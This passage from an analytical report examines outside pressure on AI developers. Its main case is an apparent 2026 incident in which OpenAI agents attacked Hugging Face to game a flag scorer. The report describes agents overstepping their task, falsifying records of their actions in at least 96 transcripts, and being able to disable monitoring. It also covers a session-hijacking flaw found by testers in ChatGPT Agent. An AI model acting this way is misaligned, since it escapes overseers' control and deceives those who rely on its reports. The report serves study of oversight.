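- **Motive.** Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check.
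- **Concealment.** At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The ones the investigators found were small experiments.
- **Awareness.** Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

The finding about motive corrected OpenAI's first account. By 26 August, OpenAI was also saying, in a report that drew partly on the outside investigation, that most agents already had the right flag when they attacked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. The investigators said the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but readers cannot check the wording.

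OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the attack. Why nobody acted on this is an important question for anyone designing oversight, but it was outside the investigators' remit, and only OpenAI has examined it.

### OpenAI's pauses and rule changes

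The dates show how little of OpenAI's response could have resulted from the published report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses research runs in which its most advanced models can execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 29 July | The outside investigation begins |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its upcoming model, Astra, may have critical cyber capabilities, and slows its development |
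| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, keeps its largest run on hold and expands monitoring |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also introduced compulsory monitoring of training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

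OpenAI attributed these measures to the attack itself and Astra's abilities, both of which are more convincing explanations than the investigation. The investigators had been sharing drafts, so they may have influenced OpenAI in private, but their role did not include assessing its remedies.

On 26 August, OpenAI announced clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. It also said it was training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes fit the outsiders' findings, but OpenAI had reached similar conclusions itself. Two days later it restarted its largest run, so the report did not prolong the pause.

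The report had a clearer effect on public debate. According to Platformer, it renewed discussion of whether lawmakers should help slow the development of frontier models. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the September pledges to host evaluators came within weeks.

It is too early to say whether OpenAI's changes will last. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test based on the attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and its October admission about agents that could disable monitoring is a reason for doubt.

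### Five shorter cases

**Sexualised images on X.** In January 2026, users were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January the company restricted the image tool on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The timing suggests that governments forced the stricter rule, though bad publicity may also have contributed. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok afterwards.

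**Flaws in ChatGPT Agent.** In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. It found a way to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. This is the clearest success of the five because the testers reported specific flaws and OpenAI had no other obvious reason to fix them that day. But the fix took little effort, and leaving the flaws open would have endangered OpenAI's customers.

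**The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The letter came too late to have prompted either report, but criticism from experts and journalists that spring may have led Google to publish them sooner. The Midas Project's complaint about Gemini's Deep Think mode in February 2026 suggests that the problem continued.

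**"Pacing the Frontier".** In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ. The companies soon adopted the word "pacing". But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The employees gave executives a term they could all accept and perhaps encouraged them, but there is no evidence that the letter slowed the development of any model.

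In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, although outsiders had praised, graded and quoted it. The company argued that pausing on its own would do little good while competitors carried on. Critics could embarrass Anthropic, but no regulator, court or contract could hold it to the pledge, and publicity put less pressure on it than competition did.

### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Power behind the outsiders | What the company changed | Other explanations | Did it last? | Outsiders' influence |
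|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Attorneys general could block it | Kept part of the non-profit's control | Defence against Musk's bid | So far, with official oversight | Probably large, through the officials |
| Hugging Face investigation | Access by invitation, then publicity | Gave more data and corrected its account | OpenAI's own investigation | The public record remains | Clear on evidence, small on the pauses |
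| Sexualised images | Governments could block the service or fine the company | Restricted image editing | Bad publicity | Partly | Probably large |
| ChatGPT Agent | Government testers with the company's cooperation | Fixed the flaws | Protecting customers | No sign that the flaws returned | Large |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro letter | Publicity | Nothing clearly linked to the letter | Earlier criticism | A similar complaint followed | None visible |
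| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees' public support | Adopted the language of pacing | The attack and Astra's abilities | The word did; OpenAI's largest run restarted | Uncertain |
| Anthropic's pledge | Publicity | Dropped the pledge | Competition | The pledge has not returned | Failed |

In the successful cases, someone could make the company worse off for refusing. Attorneys general could block OpenAI's restructuring, governments could cut off Grok's users, and customers could have suffered from the flaw in ChatGPT Agent. Press coverage alone is sometimes enough, as when OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms in 2024, but OpenAI gave up little by doing so. Pausing a frontier model is a much larger sacrifice, and embarrassment was not enough to make Anthropic do it.

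The demand also has to be specific. OpenAI's engineers could close a security hole, and its lawyers could write a safety condition into the new company's certificate of incorporation. A company can agree to a general call to slow down without doing anything measurable.

Most of these cases were included because a developer changed its conduct, so they cannot show how often pressure works. Suppose outsiders make 100 demands and companies meet ten. If journalists report all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, readers will conclude that pressure works two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 10%. Some successes also go unreported, as when a company quietly fixes a fault that an evaluator raised in private.

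Researchers could make a better estimate by starting with outsiders' requests instead of the outcomes. They could list every public request that outsiders made of a developer in a given year, record who could enforce each one, and check a year later what the company had done.
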